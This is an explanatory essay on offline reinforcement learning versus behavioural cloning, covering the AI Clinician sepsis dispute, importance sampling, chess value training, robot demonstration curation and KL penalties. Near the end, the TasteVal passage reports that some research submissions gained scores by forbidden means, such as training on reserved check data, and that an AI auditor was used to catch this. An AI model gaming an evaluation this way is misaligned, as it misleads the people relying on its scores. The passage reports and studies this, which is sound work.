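Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised a similar concern about the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), they argued that the system might recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients, because common treatments had consistently poor results while rare ones could have high but unreliable estimates. They also found that giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' policy.

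Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug score came only from patients who had needed no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician did not share this bias, since it recommended more vasopressors on average than doctors gave. This is a good answer to the charge that their system favoured doing nothing. But in giving it, they also concede that a policy can score well because of the patients it matches rather than the treatment it recommends.

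Another check was to simulate 2.5 million patients whose doctors behaved as real doctors had. The predicted death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This shows that the model describes existing practice well, but not what would happen if doctors changed their practice. The rates could match even if some effects the model attributes to treatment were really effects of severe illness.

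### Scoring a policy that nobody has tried

The scoring method in this dispute, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded histories that the new policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a history is

w = product over its steps of [new policy's probability of the action / demonstrator's probability]

Suppose a learner scores "always turn left" using the original two-route journeys, 50 in each direction. Each left-hand journey gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and each right-hand journey gets 0. The average is (50 × 2 × 2 + 50 × 0 × (−8))/100 = 2, which is the correct score for this policy, although the driver never followed it.

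The method becomes unreliable over many decisions. With ten junctions, only one journey in 1,024 would turn left every time. Doctors made about 13 decisions for each sepsis patient in the study by Gottesman and colleagues. If they had agreed with a new policy half the time at every step, only about two of the 19,275 patient histories would match it throughout, so the score would depend mostly on chance.

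Gottesman and colleagues found that one estimator favoured their learned policy over the doctors', but the advantage disappeared with an estimator that did not rely on a model of the patients. A purely model-based estimate was so optimistic that it implied no patient would die. The recommendations also varied with the random starting point used to group the same patients into 100 clusters, and the resulting policies agreed on only 26% of treatments. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that changing the input features, time steps, reward or random seed could also change the learned policy significantly.

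Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote the paper by Gottesman and colleagues, so much of the criticism came from people who wanted the approach to work. The same researchers helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). Komorowski and colleagues described their system as "nowhere near ready" to choose doses for patients directly.

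Researchers later extended the methods and tested their weaknesses. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with simulated patients whose glucose levels and diabetes were hidden from the learner. Because they controlled the simulator, they could calculate a new policy's true effects, and they found that estimates from the records could be too optimistic. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that researchers were also using AI to forecast how much fluid a patient would need and to predict who would respond to it. Another 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still calls for attention to causes and for prospective evaluation on new patients before hospitals use learned treatment policies.

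### When learning from rewards beats copying

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from fixed records that include rewards, as the AI Clinician did. At the junction, the learner works backwards from the recorded rewards, so the −10 counts against the right turn. The learner therefore always turns left, although the driver it learned from turned left only half the time.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared this approach mathematically with cloning. They considered a *conservative* learner, which subtracts a penalty from an action's estimated value that is larger the less often the action appears in the records. The penalty addresses Jeter and colleagues' worry that estimates for rare treatments are unreliable, but it does not address confounding, which can distort the estimates for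 common treatments too.

Their comparison depends on a number C*, which measures how well the records cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a situation and how often the records contain it. For a perfect demonstrator, C* is 1. For the two-route driver it is 2, because the best policy always goes left and she does so half the time. Leaving out constant factors, the expected loss compared with the best policy is at most

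Cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|Hι/N

Offline reinforcement learning: √(C*|S|Hι/N) + C*|S|Hι/N

Here |S| is the number of situations, N is the number of recorded steps, and ι is a factor that grows very slowly. The effective horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps. The formulas assume that rewards are scaled so that the rewards in any journey total at most 1.

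As N grows, both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink towards zero, but the first term for cloning does not depend on N and stays at H/2 when C* = 2. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that cloning will do worse. But cloning does do worse at the junction, where a perfect clone that samples its actions still averages −3 instead of 2.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, when the demonstrator is perfect, no method can guarantee a much better result than cloning unless further assumptions are made. They then consider environments in which only a few situations are *critical*. In a non-critical situation, many actions have long-run values within ε/H of the best, where ε is a small number, and the rest are clearly worse. A robot crossing a wide tunnel can head in many directions and still get through, but it has to be precise at a narrow doorway.

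A form of offline reinforcement learning can provably do better than cloning, even with near-expert data, if critical situations are rare enough. The advantage comes from non-critical situations, where the reinforcement learner can settle on any good action while the clone tries to reproduce the demonstrator's exact mixture of actions. The two methods do equally well in critical situations, because the proof assumes that the demonstrator already acts well there. The result therefore does not show that reinforcement learning finds critical choices that cloning misses. The assumption also fails at the two-route junction, which is critical because only one of its two actions is any good, since the driver picks at random there.

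Another of their results is closer to her case. If noisy records cover the situations the best policy would often reach and the actions it would often take, the limit on loss for offline reinforcement learning grows with √H, where H is the horizon, while the limit for cloning an expert grows with H. Multiplying the horizon by 100 therefore multiplies the first limit by 10 and the second by 100. The two-step driver's arbitrary turns provide this coverage because they include the good road often enough for the learner to discover its value.

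Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks with several stages, such as opening a drawer and grasping an object. The noisy data included failed attempts by a scripted controller with added randomness.

| Stages of the task | Cloning, expert data | Offline reinforcement learning, expert data | Offline reinforcement learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
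| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

With the same amount of data, the failures were far more useful than extra expert successes. However, the conditions were almost ideal for learning from outcomes, because the script's errors were random and the simulator recorded every success. The expert-data results also depended on careful tuning, before which offline reinforcement learning did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. On four tasks with human demonstrations, the tuned version did better at hammering, worse at opening a door and about the same on the other two.

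### Chess moves and their values

Chess allows a more direct comparison, because engineers can train the same network on moves or on their values. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million online games and used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained some networks to predict Stockfish's best move, which is behavioural cloning, and others to predict the value of each move.

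In a test with smaller networks and a million games, the network trained on move values solved 83.3% of chess puzzles and the clone solved 65.7%. Part of this advantage came from more data, since each position supplies about 30 move values but only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave both networks 40 million examples, the one trained on values was still 252 Elo points stronger.

The researchers think the clone does worse because the best move alone does not show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or would have lost the game. When several moves tied for best, they picked one arbitrarily, so the clone had to learn to predict some choices that made no difference to the score. They suspect that training the clone on Stockfish's whole distribution of moves would close most of the gap.

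Stockfish supplied much richer information than outcome data usually would. The record of a person's game contains only one result for all the moves she played, and nothing about how the alternatives would have turned out. The demonstrator that the networks learned from also chose the best move it could find, so this experiment measures how much extra information about good choices helps, not how well it corrects arbitrary ones.

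One of the networks' failures shows how a scoring rule can create arbitrary choices. Every forced win that Stockfish found counted as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. In overwhelming positions, a network trained on these values could not distinguish between the winning moves, and sometimes switched from one plan to another without finishing the game. A few such games ended in draws or even losses. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish again to keep the network to one plan.

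### Robots that try each strategy

A robot can also collect outcome data by practising. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) studied demonstrations that all succeeded but used different strategies. One person might pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, which works for her but is likely to fail when a robot copies it.

Their method, Demo-SCORE, first trains a robot on all the demonstrations and has it attempt the task at several stages of training. A small classifier then learns which situations tend to occur in successful attempts and which in failures. The researchers use the classifier to remove demonstrations that resemble the failures, then retrain the robot on the rest.

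In simulation, this raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points on average. On four tasks with a real robot, the average gain was almost 30 points. The method removed demonstrations of approaching a strawberry from above or gripping a pen by the edge of its cap, strategies that people might not have recognized as unreliable. In one simulated task, fewer than 100 practice attempts were enough to reach 92% success, compared with 79.9% for the original robot.

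Adding the robot's successful attempts to the original demonstrations helped less than Demo-SCORE did. With the full set of attempts, this approach reached 88.2% on the same task, compared with 94.4% for Demo-SCORE. The unreliable demonstrations remain in the data, so the robot continues to copy them.

If the robot chooses its strategy at random, its practice is a proper experiment. But the robots that Pan and colleagues studied had apparently learned only one strategy for each exact situation. If a robot grips the spoon by its edge only when the spoon starts in an awkward position, failures caused by the position may look like failures caused by the grip. And if a robot never tries one of the demonstrated strategies, the classifier gets no evidence about it, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

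The trials also end when the task does, so they miss later effects. They can show within seconds that a grip is unreliable, but a blood-drawing robot that practised this way would count every full tube as a success and keep demonstrations on both arms, even if drawing from one of them later harmed the patient.

Reinforcement learning after imitation lets the robot adjust its actions, while filtering only selects among the demonstrated ones. Engineers first train the robot to imitate the demonstrations, which gives it a reasonable starting point. They then let it practise, which produces the outcomes missing from the demonstrations, and increase the probability of actions that lead to more reward.

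### Scoring researchers by their results

Researchers choosing their next experiment face a similar problem, since two experiments can look equally promising but lead to very different discoveries. One way to judge an AI system's choices is to compare them with experts' choices. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. A model could score perfectly on this test and still share all the experts' oversights.

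*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores the results instead. On eight AI research tasks, the model under test describes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts did the same with that coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task is the standard. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2.

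The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It could reach this score by making choices no expert would have made, which a test of agreement with experts would have counted as mistakes.

The score measures a whole series of choices, so it does not show which experiments mattered. To find out, researchers would have to return to the point before an experiment and try a different one, as they do when resampling a language model's reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick, easily checked results. Their method would be much slower for research whose value becomes clear only after years.

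Scoring by results creates an incentive to cheat, so without checks, a high score might come from a loophole instead of a good choice of experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for submissions that had gained their scores in forbidden ways, then confirmed each case themselves. In a third of the invalid submissions, the violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no cheating in the official submissions of the four current frontier models.

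### Why arbitrary choices are easy to change

When engineers improve a clone by reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The system then maximises

average reward − λ × KL(new policy ‖ clone)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Always going left had an infinite divergence in the cloning loss, which averages over the demonstrator's turns, but this penalty averages over the new policy's turns. Changing from even odds to always left therefore costs only

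1 × ln(1/0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The change raises the average reward from −3 to 2, a gain of 5, so it is worthwhile for any λ below about 7.2. The cost would be higher if the clone rarely went left to begin with:

| Clone's original share of left turns | Cost of changing to always left |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 0% | Infinite |

Arbitrary choices are therefore among those that need the least divergence to correct, unless the demonstrators all shared a habit. With a total divergence of 7, a system could switch entirely to one option on ten choices that the demonstrators split evenly, but on only one choice where they picked the other option 99% of the time.

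However, always turning right incurs the same penalty of 0.69. Suppose the engineers' reward covers only the first two steps after the junction, and the right-hand road earns an extra 0.1 for its smoother surface. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the clone's odds of turning right by exp(0.1/λ). With λ = 0.05, that is about 7.4, so a clone that began with even odds would turn right on 88% of its journeys and usually receive the −10. If the demonstrators had known about the loss and turned right only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise that share to only about 7%.

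The penalty thus protects choices that people make consistently but does little to protect arbitrary ones, even when they matter just as much. A stronger penalty would make the flawed reward less harmful but would also make a good reward less effective. Engineers who have long-run outcomes for even a small set of journeys could use them to test the reward before training. If those journeys go better on the left and the reward gives the right a higher score, the reward is leaving something out.
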